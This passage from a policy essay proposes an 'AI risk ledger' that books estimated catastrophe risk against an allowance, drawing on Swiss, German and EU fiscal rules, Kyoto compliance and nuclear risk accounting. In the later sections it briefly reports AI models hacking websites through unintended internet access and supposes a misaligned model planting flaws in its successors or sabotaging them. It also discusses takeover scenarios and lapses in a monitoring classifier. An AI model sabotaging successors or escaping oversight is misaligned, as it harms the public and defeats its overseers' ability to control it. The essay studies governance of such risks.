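*Public finances* (2026), a report from Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, says the limit fell so far because GDP in current prices grew considerably faster than the budget had assumed. This growth removed 10 billion euros of the allowance for a weak economy, while tax receipts were only 3.5 billion euros above plan. Recalculating the limit can therefore produce a debit even in a good year, if receipts don't keep up with GDP.

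The overrun had no consequences. As cash.ch reports, the German rule applies to the budget parliament draws up, not to the final settlement, so the government had not formally broken the constitution. It charged the 0.4 billion euros to an account with about 55 billion in credit. The Bundesbank puts the credit at 57.6 billion after the debit. On either figure, Germany could accumulate debits of about 100 billion euros, some 250 times the 2025 overrun, before the statute required any repayment.

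### Credits from easy limits

Germany would have an even larger credit if it had kept what it accumulated in the ledger's first five years. The constitution gave the government until 2016 to reach the normal limit. Until then, it measured borrowing against a limit that started from the 2010 structural deficit of 2.21% of GDP and fell by 0.31 percentage points a year. Tax receipts rose and interest costs fell, so borrowing dropped much faster than the limit.

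The government listed the resulting entries in its reply to a parliamentary question, the Bundestag's *Konsolidierungsbestrebungen für den Bundeshaushalt 2025* (2024):

| Billion euros | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 25.1 | 30.7 | 22.3 | 34.9 | 18.4 |
| Running total | 25.1 | 55.9 | 78.2 | 113.1 | 131.5 |

The Bundesbank complained that such a buffer would free the government from correcting later overruns. At the end of 2015 the government deleted the whole balance, as the statute required. Switzerland had done the same in 2006 with the 6.3 billion francs from its own transition.

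Deleting the credit solved the problem only for a while. Germany built up another 47.7 billion euros between 2016 and 2019, this time under the normal limit. The government says this credit is not real money and creates no room in later budgets. Members of the opposition party AfD asked whether it might do so indirectly, since a government could understate its spending in the budget, exceed the limit and face no consequences while the account was in credit. The government replied that this would violate the principles of budgeting and deliberately circumvent the debt brake. That is a good legal answer, but it implies that the account would not stop such a government and that other rules would have to.

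Germany also found a legal way to carry good budget results into later years. Between 2014 and 2018 the government paid 48.2 billion euros into a general reserve, and in 2023 it withdrew 37.5 billion. Under the debt brake, a payment into the reserve counts as spending and a withdrawal counts as a receipt. Money left out of the reserve would have become a credit in the control account, which later budgets could not use. The ban on using credits therefore applied only to room that the government had not moved into the reserve.

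The Kyoto Protocol had no such ban. A country that emitted less than its allowance could keep the unused units for the next period or sell them to a country that had exceeded its own. Each unit covered one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. Carbon Market Watch (2013), a campaign group, put the surplus from the first period at over 13 billion tonnes, of which Russia held 5.8 billion and Ukraine 2.6 billion. Many formerly communist countries had received targets well above what they were emitting at the time.

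These credits had the same origin as Germany's but could do more harm, because a country over its limit could buy Russian units and erase its overrun from the record although nobody had cut emissions. At a conference in Doha in December 2012, governments restricted the use of the surplus in the second period. By then its holders regarded the units as property, which made them much harder to delete than Germany's credits had been.

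### The EU's yearly limit

An EU reform in force since April 2024 gives each member state a path for its net expenditure, which is roughly the spending it finances itself, excluding interest. The Council, where the national governments meet, sets the highest growth rate allowed each year. The European Commission (2026) records deviations from that path in a control account and should prepare a report if the country's debt is above 60% of GDP, its budget is not close to balance, and its debits exceed 0.3% of GDP in one year or 0.6% in total.

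Suppose a country's net expenditure is 45% of GDP and may grow by 3% a year. If it grows by 4%, the debit is about 0.45% of GDP, which exceeds the yearly limit. If it grows by 3.5% every year, each debit is only about 0.23%, but the total exceeds the cumulative limit in the third year. The cumulative limit catches repeated small overruns that a yearly limit alone would miss.

The cumulative limit is close to the Swiss one. Six per cent of Swiss federal spending is also about 0.6% of GDP, although the EU counts all levels of government and the Swiss account only the federal one. The more important difference is the yearly test. A Swiss or German government with a large credit can exceed its limit by any amount the credit covers, but an EU country with the same credit would still fail the yearly test if it overspent by more than 0.3% of GDP. The yearly test therefore limits the damage an old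 credit can do, even if nobody deletes the credit.

But the EU account does not cut the next year's allowance automatically. Crossing a limit leads to a report, which may lead to an excessive deficit procedure. The Council sets a deadline for correction only if that procedure is opened. The Commission and the governments have to judge each case along the way.

In spring 2026 the Commission assessed 2025 and 2026 together. Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries* reports that it found no grounds for a deficit procedure against Germany, Estonia, Latvia or Slovenia. The Commission's press release, *2026 Spring Semester Package presents a roadmap for advancing economic resilience* (2026), says the assessment took into account an escape clause for defence spending. The Brussels Times' *EU flags Bulgaria’s budget deficit as excessive, sharpens fiscal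 scrutiny* reports that the clause was active in 17 countries and that a decision on Spain would follow.

The clause excuses up to 1.5% of GDP a year until 2028, five times the account's yearly limit. The Commission applies the clause before booking a debit, so the excused amount never enters the balance. Switzerland, by contrast, records exceptional spending in a second account and must repay it. Germany also leaves its emergency loans out of the control account, but the law requires a plan to repay them. The Bundesbank puts the amount still to be repaid at 324.7 billion euros.

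The EU has also begun to widen the exemption. Dombrovskis said in *Remarks by Commissioner Dombrovskis at the press conference* that countries could ask to use part of it for energy measures, up to 0.3% of GDP a year and 0.6% in total from 2026 to 2028. These figures happen to match the account's limits, but they cap what a country may leave out of the account.

Some critics would like even more discretion. In March 2026 the European Fiscal Board, which advises the Commission, objected to "a rather mechanical approach" to the 2026 draft budgets, according to Agence Europe. The objection is fair where a single indicator misses something important about an economy, but a tally has to be fairly mechanical to be of any use, or governments would negotiate over every debit.

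### A surcharge of 30%

Under the Kyoto Protocol, most industrialised countries had an emissions allowance for 2008 to 2012. The treaty's compliance committee had one branch that gave advice and another that could impose consequences. Climate Action Network (2021), an alliance of environmental groups, describes the advisory branch as an "early warning system" for countries likely to miss their targets.

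The rules that the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention, adopted in December 2005 gave countries a last chance to comply. After experts had reviewed emissions for the final year, a country had 100 days to buy enough units to cover its excess. If it was still over its allowance, the enforcement branch had to do three things:

- deduct 1.3 times the excess from the country's allowance for the second period;
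- require a plan, within three months, for meeting the next target;
- suspend the country's right to sell units.

If a country exceeded its allowance by 100 million tonnes, it would lose 130 million tonnes from the next one. A UNFCCC negotiating text from 2000 lists two aims that help to explain the figure. The first was to restore the excess tonnes to the environment, which a deduction of 100 million would do, and the second was to create incentives to comply. If the deduction only matched the excess, a country could put off every difficult cut, and the excess gases would warm the climate in the meantime.

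The surcharge works like interest. If a country repays five years after the overrun, the 30% surcharge is equivalent to about 5.4% a year. Neither the Swiss nor the German account has a surcharge. They have less need for one because a government that overspends already has to pay interest to its lenders, whereas a country that emits too much has no lender to charge it interest.

Whether 30% was enough depended on how quickly the cost of cutting emissions would fall. Suppose avoiding a tonne costs 20 euros now and 15 euros in five years. Repaying 1.3 tonnes in five years would cost 19.50 euros, so waiting is slightly cheaper. The surcharge makes waiting unprofitable only if the cost falls by less than about 23%.

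A worse weakness was that the deduction came from an allowance that didn't exist yet. Governments still had to negotiate the targets for the second period, and a country that expected to lose 130 million tonnes could ask for a target 130 million tonnes looser. The rules also fixed the rate of 1.3 only for the first overrun and left later rates to a treaty amendment.

### Canada leaves before repayment

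Canada had promised to keep its emissions 6% below their 1990 level, but they rose well above that level. On 12 December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw from the protocol. He put the cost of complying at about 14 billion Canadian dollars and argued that a treaty without targets for the United States and China could not work.

The treaty allowed any country to leave with one year's notice. Canada's withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the first period ended. The enforcement branch could not calculate an excess until experts had reviewed the final year's emissions, and they finished that review well after the period ended. Canada therefore left before anyone could book the debit, and the protocol had no penalty for leaving.

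Canada's overrun was so large that its government would probably have refused to repay it even without the surcharge, at one tonne for one tonne. But a surcharge increases what a country owes if it stays, without changing the consequences of leaving, so it gives the countries with the biggest overruns the strongest reason to leave. It is more likely to have influenced countries that were slightly over their limits, for which buying some units was easier than a public quarrel.

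Canada could have avoided the deduction without withdrawing. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but accepted no target for the second period, which left no allowance to deduct from. The amendment containing the new targets came into force only on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period. A country that exceeded its target could therefore avoid the deduction by leaving, by refusing the next target or by negotiating a looser one. Requiring a deposit in advance, which a country would lose if it left, would have removed the first option.

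National governments can't withdraw from their own constitutions, but they can exempt spending from the fiscal rules in them. In 2025 Germany amended its constitution to exempt defence and related spending above 1% of GDP from the borrowing limit. The exemption covered 28.6 billion euros of borrowing that year, about 70 times the overrun recorded in the control account, and the government plans to borrow 57.6 billion euros under it in 2026.

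## What an AI risk ledger would record

An AI risk ledger would compare the estimated risk of a catastrophe in each period with an agreed allowance and carry the difference forward. Unlike spending or emissions, that risk is a probability, which nobody can observe even after the period is over.

### Published risk budgets

Several researchers already treat AI risk as something to budget. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes a developer's risk tolerance as a budget to divide among the capabilities it wants to build. A developer focused on coding, for example, might allot more of it to the risk of cyberattacks. *CENTRY* (2026) divides a single AI system's risk budget among its datasets, hardware and models, and keeps updating its estimate of how much each one uses. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) applies the idea to fleets of AI agents, which are programs that carry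 out tasks on their own. Its method blocks some risky actions before the agents can complete them.

The proposal closest to a national rule is in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The US government would cap the existential risk that each leading AI company may incur, for example at 1% a month. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates.

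These proposals supply an allowance and an estimate made in advance. The running balance described below and the rules for revising and booking estimates are original adaptations of the Swiss account. The figures in the worked examples are invented.

A good reason to add a running balance to a monthly cap is that the cap allows more total risk the longer it applies. If three companies each run a 1% risk of catastrophe a month, the total risk reaches 40% after about 17 months. The AI Futures Project aims for roughly that total over the period in which AI goes from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything. It thinks this would take 18 months at full speed. If the rules stretch the period to 30 months, the same cap allows a total risk of about 60%.

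### What the allowance covers

A risk allowance means little without a definition of catastrophe. A bill promoted by the Future of Life Institute (2026) sets the threshold at 100 deaths or 1 billion dollars of property damage, in one event or over twelve months. MIT FutureTech sets it at more than a million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence. A risk of 1% a year might be acceptable under the bill's definition but would be extremely high under MIT FutureTech's. The AI Futures Project admits that its own example is "enormously high", since US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure condition at most once in a billion flight hours.

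Ideally, the project would set separate limits for different degrees of harm, and a ledger would need a separate account for each. Some outcomes are also hard to date. An AI takeover could count as complete when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data centre, or only when a billion people are dead. The earlier sign is more useful, because by the time the later one appears there may be no government left to act on the ledger.

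Probabilities also don't add up the way francs do. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the AI Futures Project's cap with hazards instead. A hazard is the chance that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet, and hazards can be added over time:

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−total hazard)

A hazard of 0.12 a year gives a probability of about 11% for that year. Adding ten such probabilities would give an impossible 113%, whereas ten hazards of 0.12 add up to 1.2, which corresponds to a probability of 70%. For risks of 1% or less a year, the two measures are so close that a ledger could record either.

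Gan also separates the hazard of having a model in use, which builds up every month, from the hazard of training a stronger one, which depends on how far capabilities advance. A ledger would need to record both. Suppose a developer may incur a risk of 1% a year and its existing models account for 0.05% a month. Those models use up 0.6% a year even if the developer stops training, which leaves 0.4% for training new ones.

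### The two estimates and the entry

Assessors would make the advance estimate before a developer trains or releases a model, much as forecasters estimate receipts before the Swiss parliament adopts a budget. After the period ends, they would revise it using incidents, new evaluations and audits. The balance would then change by the following entry:

entry = risk allowance − revised estimate

Unlike the Swiss ceiling, the allowance stays fixed after the period ends, and the amount "spent" remains an estimate.

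The revised estimate should be the probability of catastrophe that an informed assessor would have given at the start of the period, knowing what later came to light about the models and their safeguards. It should not take into account whether a catastrophe occurred, because the risk for any year without one would then be revised to zero, and every entry would be a credit until a catastrophe came.

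A year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that a developer's safeguards work. Suppose assessors think the safeguards are equally likely to be good, with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe a year, or poor, with a 10% risk. Their estimate of the annual risk is then 5.05%, and after one year without a catastrophe it should fall only to about 4.8%.

Three years in the ledger might look like this:

| Per cent | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
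|---|---|---|---|
| Risk allowance | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Advance estimate | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Revised estimate | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Entry | +0.3 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Balance | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

In year 2 the developer planned to stay within its allowance, but an audit later found that its monitoring had been off for several months. The debit of 0.6 combines a planned margin of 0.1 and an estimation error of −0.7. The published ledger should list both parts, because the Swiss balance shows how easily unspent room can hide forecast bias.

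According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, which are programs that screen user requests and model answers. Anthropic retroactively worsened its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. If assessors put that risk at 0.02% a month with the classifier working and 0.05% without it, the discovery would reduce the developer's balance by 0.33 points.

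The Swiss don't revise an entry when they learn that the economy was stronger than they thought, but assessors should correct the entries in an AI ledger, because some of the most important facts come out late. They could book each correction when they discover the error and note which months it concerns, so that the original estimate stays on record.

A risk ledger cannot replace a limit set in advance. As the AI Futures Project points out, checking afterwards doesn't work when a single failure is irreversible. *The Irreversibility Budget* distinguishes hard budgets, which can block an action, from advisory budgets, which count risk only after the action and so cannot enforce safety. A risk ledger is advisory in this sense, even if an overrun has consequences later.

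### Whether past risk can be owed

If the Confederation overspends by a billion francs, it owes a billion francs. Excess greenhouse gases stay in the air. But if a developer takes a 3% risk of catastrophe in a year when it was allowed 1%, and no catastrophe follows, the excess risk leaves behind no debt or pollution to clear.

Some of the risk from earlier years may remain. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could leave a hidden flaw in the code or training data of its successors that causes damage years later. Assessors should include that risk in their estimates for those later years. If they also carried it forward as a debit, they would count it twice.

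The case against carrying the rest forward is strong. Presumably the allowance balances the benefits of AI against its dangers. If 1% was the right balance before the overrun, getting through the overrun unharmed doesn't make it wrong. Lowering next year's allowance would sacrifice some of AI's benefits to compensate for a harm that never happened. This objection doesn't apply to ledgers of money or emissions, so a risk ledger needs its own reasons for carrying the rest forward.

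#### A limit on total risk

One such reason is that people may care about the total risk. An allowance of 1% a year for ten years permits a total of about 9.5%. If the developer takes 3% in the first year and 1% in each of the other nine, the total is 11.3%. To stay within the original limit, it would have to average about 0.8% in those nine years.

Once the first year has passed without a catastrophe, though, that year's 3% risk is over. Nine more years at 1% carry a risk of 8.6%, the same as they would have without the overrun. If 1% a year was the best available trade-off, the ledger should not carry the overrun forward.

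The argument for starting afresh is less convincing if the developer had agreed to a limit on total risk, for example because other countries or the public accepted AI development only on that condition. Starting afresh would then break a promise. Ignoring past risk also makes it easy to keep extending the horizon. A developer willing to accept a 1% risk each year would have no reason to stop in any year it survived, even though the risk adds up to 63% over a century.

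This argument also works in the developer's favour. If only the total matters, a developer that took 0.5% in one year should be free to take 1.5% in the next.

#### The incentive not to overrun

A developer that expects a lower allowance after an overrun has a reason to avoid one, even if the overrun did no harm. Legal liability applies only once harm has occurred, so it doesn't penalize harmless overruns. The Future of Life Institute's bill, for example, would make developers pay for catastrophic harm they cause, but a developer that ran a large risk without causing such harm would pay nothing. There might also be no court left to award damages after the worst catastrophes.

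The incentive argument also supports other penalties for excess risk, including a fine. Unlike a fine, a lower allowance reduces risk directly, and a rich company can't simply pay it off. But it takes effect later, and a developer that expects to gain a decisive lead from one reckless training run may not care about its allowance two years later. Canada's exit from the Kyoto Protocol also shows that a promise to repay does little to bind a participant that can leave without penalty.

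A penalty can also make the estimates less accurate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes one argument for Anthropic's new safety policy. Under the old policy, reaching a higher capability threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. A debit would give developers the same kind of incentive to report a low risk, so it can work as a deterrent only if somebody else makes the estimates.

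#### Evidence of biased estimates

Repeated debits also suggest that the next estimate will be too low. Suppose assessors estimate a developer's risk at 0.8% for five periods in a row and later revise each figure to 1.2%. If they then estimate 0.8% for the sixth period, the regulator should probably treat it as 1.2%.

This is the best of the three reasons because it concerns only future risk and doesn't treat past risk as a debt. It therefore justifies less than full repayment. The five overruns in the example add up to 1 percentage point against an allowance of 1%, but the regulator only needs to multiply the next estimate by 1.5. Once the assessors have corrected their method, the old debits no longer matter.

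The evidence also takes time to collect. If errors are equally likely in either direction, five underestimates in a row happen by chance about 3% of the time. Anthropic said in its February 2026 risk report that it expected to publish such reports every three to six months, so five of them would take 15 to 30 months. By then the assessors might be assessing a very different kind of model. If the people who revise the estimates share the blind spots of those who made them, the bias won't show up at all, just as a trend GDP figure that is always too high doesn't show up in the Swiss account.

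### How nuclear plants book risk

Nuclear engineers already keep accounts of risks that came to nothing. They use computer models to estimate a plant's core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor core. Taking a pump out of service for repairs raises this frequency for a while. EPRI's *CRM Tutorial* (2026), training material from the US power industry's research institute, gives the formula for the extra risk:

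added probability = (frequency during the repair − normal frequency) × time

Suppose a plant normally has a frequency of 10 in a million per year, and a repair raises it to 50 in a million per year for a tenth of a year. The repair adds a probability of 4 in a million. Engineers can add up these increases for all of a year's repairs and compare the total with the plant's normal 10 in a million for the year.

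The formula doesn't include any repayment. It is useful for showing which combinations of repairs are dangerous and how long they can safely last. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also reviews past operating events to find precursors, which are events that could have led to core damage. It uses the results partly to improve its risk models. This resembles the argument from biased estimates, and it is useful even though nobody owes anything for a near miss.

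The nuclear case also shows how estimates can go wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, complained that plant risk assessments assumed full compliance with safety requirements and no design problems, although plants reported more than a thousand violations and hundreds of design problems every year. Both assumptions make the estimated risk too low. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), writing for the regulator, acknowledge that the Fukushima accident raised questions about the need for such models, but still call them an important tool for decisions.

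Even so, nuclear engineers have a big advantage over AI assessors. Pumps and valves fail often enough that engineers can measure their failure rates and build the overall estimate from them. The NRC also has guidance on when a plant's model is good enough to use in decisions, including a technical standard that covers both core damage and large early releases of radioactivity.

### How well anyone can estimate AI risk

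AI assessors have much less to build on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls risk modelling for the most advanced AI "nascent" compared with other safety-critical industries. It notes that historical data are sparse or absent, particularly for rare and severe harms, so assessors may have to rely on expert judgement, whose limits in this field remain underexplored.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends using Bayesian statistics to update experts' initial probabilities as evaluation results and observations of new behaviour come in. This is a sensible way to revise the advance estimate, but when there is little evidence, the result depends mostly on the initial probabilities.

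Their starting points are far apart:

| Estimate | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (AI Futures Project) | Irreversible AI takeover | 18 months of full-speed development |
| 25% (Samotsvety, a forecasting group) | Takeover by misaligned AI | Up to 2100 |
| 5% (median in a 2023 survey) | Extinction-level event | Not stated |

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses 75% as the upper end of its range and tests 25% as an alternative. Lawfare reports that in a survey of over 2,500 AI experts, a tenth put the risk at 25% or more.

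If each estimate's risk is spread evenly over the period it covers, the AI Futures figure comes to a hazard of about 7.7% a month and Samotsvety's 2022 figure to about 0.03%. Most of that 250-fold gap arises because the two groups answered different questions. AI Futures assumes that the dangerous period has begun, while Samotsvety's estimate covers decades in which it may never begin. Whoever keeps the ledger would have to ask every assessor the same question about the same months, and nobody yet knows how much of the disagreement would remain.

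The averaging rule can then determine whether a year is recorded as a debit or a credit. Suppose three assessors estimate the year's risk at 0.05%, 0.5% and 5%, and the allowance is 1%. The year is a debit if the keeper uses the mean, which is 1.85%, and a credit if the keeper uses the median, which is 0.5%. The keeper would have to choose the rule before seeing the estimates.

More elaborate models don't remove this problem, because they need the same judgements as inputs. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the AI Futures figures and states that they describe a scenario and are not estimates of catastrophe risk. Gan uses them too and stresses that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard. In his scenario, the final model's hazard without protection is 57 times the permitted level, so safety research has to halve the hazard almost six times.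 If that research is half as productive as assumed, the same work leaves the hazard at about 7.5 times the permitted level.

#### Ratings in words

Developers mostly avoid the problem by rating risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk of models contributing to a later catastrophe through their own misaligned actions "very low, but not fully negligible". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the company had raised its general rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

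The August report defines risk as a quantity, the total expected harm from misaligned computations after safeguards. It divides this into the probability that misalignment occurs, the harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi accepts the definition but doubts that anyone can measure its parts. Anthropic also rates these parts in words.

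A ledger can't add "low" to "very low". *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) explains that Anthropic's safety levels have the same limitation, because they rank models by risk without specifying how much riskier one level is than the next. The August rating also mixes the level of risk with Anthropic's uncertainty about it. According to thezvi, Anthropic's arguments pointed to a very low risk, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain of them.

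Assessors could express that uncertainty better with numbers. If they are 90% sure that the risk is 0.01% but think there is a 10% chance that it is 5%, their estimate should be about 0.5%, fifty times their best guess. Most of that estimate comes from the chance that their best guess is wrong, which is useful for a regulator to know.

Outside reviewers haven't supplied the missing numbers. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that the risk from models automating research was very low. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. But the AI Futures Project notes that METR's own risk report contains no quantitative estimates either, and that its proposed cap would need them.

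On this evidence, nobody could run a credible ledger for existential risk today, but one for smaller catastrophes looks more feasible. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives a fictional example in which a developer must keep the yearly risk of causing $500 million of damage through cyberattacks below 1%. Smaller attacks of the same kind happen often enough that assessors could compare some of their estimates with what actually happened. But accurate estimates of cyberattack risk would be only weak evidence that the same assessors could estimate the risk of an AI takeover.

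### Who could keep the ledger

A developer knows its own models best, but it has an interest in a low estimate. Governments have interests too. The AI Futures Project warns that a hostile government could use risk assessments to punish a company, and that a biased judgement is much harder to prove than a false report about computing power. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) questioned 166 experts, who generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set risk thresholds alone.

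Investors are another possible source of estimates. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens. The price of such a bond would imply a probability of the disaster, and the developer wouldn't control that estimate. This could work for a disaster that costs billions, but not for human extinction, because investors wouldn't be alive to bear the loss and so would have no reason to price it in.

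The job should probably be split. Several outside groups could make the advance estimates, others could revise them, and a public office could do the arithmetic and publish the entries. Having different people revise the estimates would make bias harder to hide, and the published entries would show whether an assessor was always too lenient. The AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure assessors, so companies should not be able to choose or dismiss them.

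The assessors would need far more access than an auditor of federal accounts. Gan points out that verifying a pause only requires checking that nobody is training or improving models, while verifying a cap on risk requires assessing the risk itself. For its review, METR (2026) received non-public material from Anthropic. The AI Futures Project wants assessors to have the same access as employees, and considers placing them inside the companies. Assessors would at least need to see training plans, safeguards and internal models, since the model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release may be its most capable.

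External reviewers' access also has to be compulsory. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has rules for choosing these reviewers and giving them access, but the policy is voluntary. According to thezvi, the trust that can request an external review of Anthropic's reports did not request one in August.

Assessors need old records as well as current ones to revise an estimate. In Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. According to thezvi, the company noticed only in a large retrospective review, prompted by events at OpenAI. If Anthropic had deleted the logs, no assessor could have recorded the risk in the ledger.

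## How an AI risk ledger could force later correction

Suppose a regulator allows a developer a 0.1% risk of catastrophe a year for five years, or about 0.5% in total. The estimated risk for the first year is 0.1%, as planned. After the second year, assessors discover that the safeguards were weaker than they had thought, and raise that year's estimate from 0.1% to 0.3%. The ledger now shows a debit of 0.2 percentage points, and the developer has three years left to offset it.

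Under full repayment, the developer must subtract 0.2 percentage points from the 0.3 it could otherwise use in those three years. This leaves about 0.033% a year and keeps the five-year total at 0.5%.

A rule copied from Switzerland would be milder. If the deadline applies only to the part of a debit above 0.05 points, the developer must make up 0.15 points in three years. Its limit falls to 0.05% a year, and the total ends near 0.55%. It must still make up the remaining 0.05 points, but has no deadline for doing so.

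A credit from earlier years would remove even this correction. Suppose the ledger had run for eight years, and each year assessors expected a risk of 0.1% and later lowered the estimate to 0.05%. The developer would start with a credit of 0.4 points, and the overrun would reduce it to 0.2. Its limit would stay at 0.1% a year, and the total would reach 0.7%. It could repeat the overrun in year 3 and still face no correction.

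The most risk that such a rule tolerates, once every deadline has passed, is:

highest total = sum of allowances + opening credit + overdraft without a deadline

With the credit and the threshold in the example, that is 0.95%, almost twice the 0.5% that the regulator announced.

If assessors finish reviewing year 2 only after year 3 has begun under the normal limit, the whole overrun must be offset in years 4 and 5. This would use up both years' allowances, which total 0.2 points, so the developer could take no risk at all in either year. An overrun in year 5 could be offset only if the ledger continued beyond that year.

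A three-year deadline may also be far too long for AI. In the AI Futures Project's 18-month scenario, a developer could pass through the whole dangerous period before its first deadline. A working ledger would probably need monthly entries and deadlines of a few months.

### What the developer would have to change

Suppose models already in use account for 0.04 percentage points of the yearly 0.1%, and training stronger ones accounts for the other 0.06. Under a limit of 0.05%, the developer has 0.01 points left for training, a sixth of what it had planned. Under a limit of 0.033%, stopping all training isn't enough, so the developer also has to withdraw a model, restrict who can use it or add safeguards.

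Delaying a training run is the least reliable way to make up for excess risk. Moving a run from year 5 to year 6 improves the developer's five-year account, but in Gan's model the run is just as dangerous unless safety research progresses in the meantime. The regulator should therefore keep the ledger open until the postponed run takes place.

Delay can even add risk, because existing models stay in use for longer. Gan calculates that if safety research achieves nothing in his scenario, restricting the computing power for AI research raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and making developers do their research with older models raises it by 16.8 points. If safety research works as well as he assumes, a 12-month pause at the start, with the research computing power moved to safety, cuts the probability from 75% to 15%. These figures depend on the AI Futures Project's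 guesses, but they show that a regulator can't assume delay reduces risk.

Checking whether a developer has really gone from 0.1% to 0.033% would also be hard. The AI Futures Project describes some limits that auditors could verify more easily:

- a temporary pause on improving the strongest models;
- minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes;
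- a ban on using models for AI research until nine months after their training.

A regulator could turn a debit into one of these limits, for example by lengthening the nine months. The project would still prefer a limit on risk itself if assessors can run it well, because that also rewards remedies other than slowing down, such as safer but more expensive designs and closer monitoring. For example, a company that catches a model trying to sabotage its successor should withdraw that model, but a general slowdown gives the company no particular reason to do so. It may be best to let the developer choose a remedy if the assessors agree that it is sufficient, and otherwise to limit the developer's computing power.

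### Five ways to tighten the rule

The example gives different results depending on how the regulator treats credits and debits:

| Rule | Limit in years 3 to 5, % a year | Five-year total, % |
|---|---|---|
| Full repayment | 0.033 | 0.50 |
| Swiss-style threshold | 0.050 | 0.55 |
| Swiss-style threshold, opening credit of 0.4 points | 0.100 | 0.70 |
| Full repayment, opening credit capped at 0.05 points | 0.050 | 0.55 |
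| Full repayment with a 30% surcharge | 0.013 | 0.44 |
| Half the overrun exempted and never repaid | 0.067 | 0.60 |

#### Limits on old credits

The credit of 0.4 points comes from models that the developer may have retired years ago. Assessors were too cautious about those models, but that is no evidence that the current ones are safe, so there is a strong case for capping the credit or giving it an expiry date.

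If only total risk matters, a developer that stayed below its allowance has earned some room to exceed it later. But if credit is capped, extra safety earns nothing once the developer reaches the cap, and if credit expires, the developer could be tempted to rush a training run before it does. The Swiss ban on planning with credits would prevent most of this, because each year's plan would have to fit the normal allowance whatever the balance.

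A cap seems better than an expiry date because nobody has to track the age of each credit. The cap could be about the size of a normal year's estimation error, which is roughly how the Swiss government thought about a reserve for its own account.

#### A deadline for the whole overrun

A deadline for everything would stop the developer from leaving the last 0.05 points unpaid indefinitely.

The objection is that small debits may be noise. Rearranging a training programme because an estimate moved by 0.01 points would be very disruptive and add very little safety. A threshold about the size of the usual error would avoid this if assessors could estimate AI risk reasonably well. At present their estimates can differ by more than the whole allowance, so a threshold that large would exempt almost any overrun from correction. Setting a longer deadline for the small remainder would be safer than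 setting no deadline.

#### A surcharge

Assessors will miss some overruns. If they find about three quarters of the excess risk, a 30% surcharge (the Kyoto Protocol's rate) roughly makes up for the rest.

But the surcharge also penalizes honest errors. If a developer ends one year 0.1 points over its allowance and the next year 0.1 points under, the two entries would normally cancel, but the surcharge leaves a debit of 0.03 points. A developer whose estimates are right on average would therefore face ever tighter limits. The surcharge also gives a developer with a large debit more reason to dispute the estimate or move abroad. In the example, a rate of 50% would use up all the remaining allowance. Reserving the surcharge for developers that hide information or deliberately exceed their limit would be more sensible.

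#### An account for emergencies

A government might want to use a poorly tested model during a large cyberattack, to find and fix the flaws the attackers are exploiting. If the ledger had no exemption for such cases, the government would probably suspend it altogether. A second account would at least keep the extra risk on record.

The danger is that competition can look like a permanent emergency. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) already requires both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report if the company decides to go ahead largely because its own systems add little to the risk that other developers impose anyway. This resembles the special majority that Switzerland requires for exceptional spending, but Anthropic doesn't record how much risk it adds and doesn't have to offset it later. In a public ledger, somebody other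 than the developer should grant the exemption, and a rival's progress alone shouldn't be enough to justify it.

#### A bar on resets

Pressure to rewrite the rules will be greatest when a debit starts to require painful corrections, as it was in Switzerland in 2003. A ban on resetting the ledger would stop a regulator from cancelling the debit at that point.

A regulator may have legitimate reasons to change an allowance, though. The AI Futures Project would relax the limit if China accelerated, and might tighten it if China adopted similar rules. A regulator could allow such changes for future years while keeping the old debit. If it raised the allowance from 0.1% to 0.15% from year 3, the developer would have 0.45 points for the next three years. Subtracting the 0.2 points it owes would leave 0.25, or about 0.083% a year. A legislature could still override the bar, but only by openly passing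 a new law.

### What companies did in 2026

No company or government has run such a ledger, but there is some evidence from 2026 about what happens after a developer takes more risk than it meant to.

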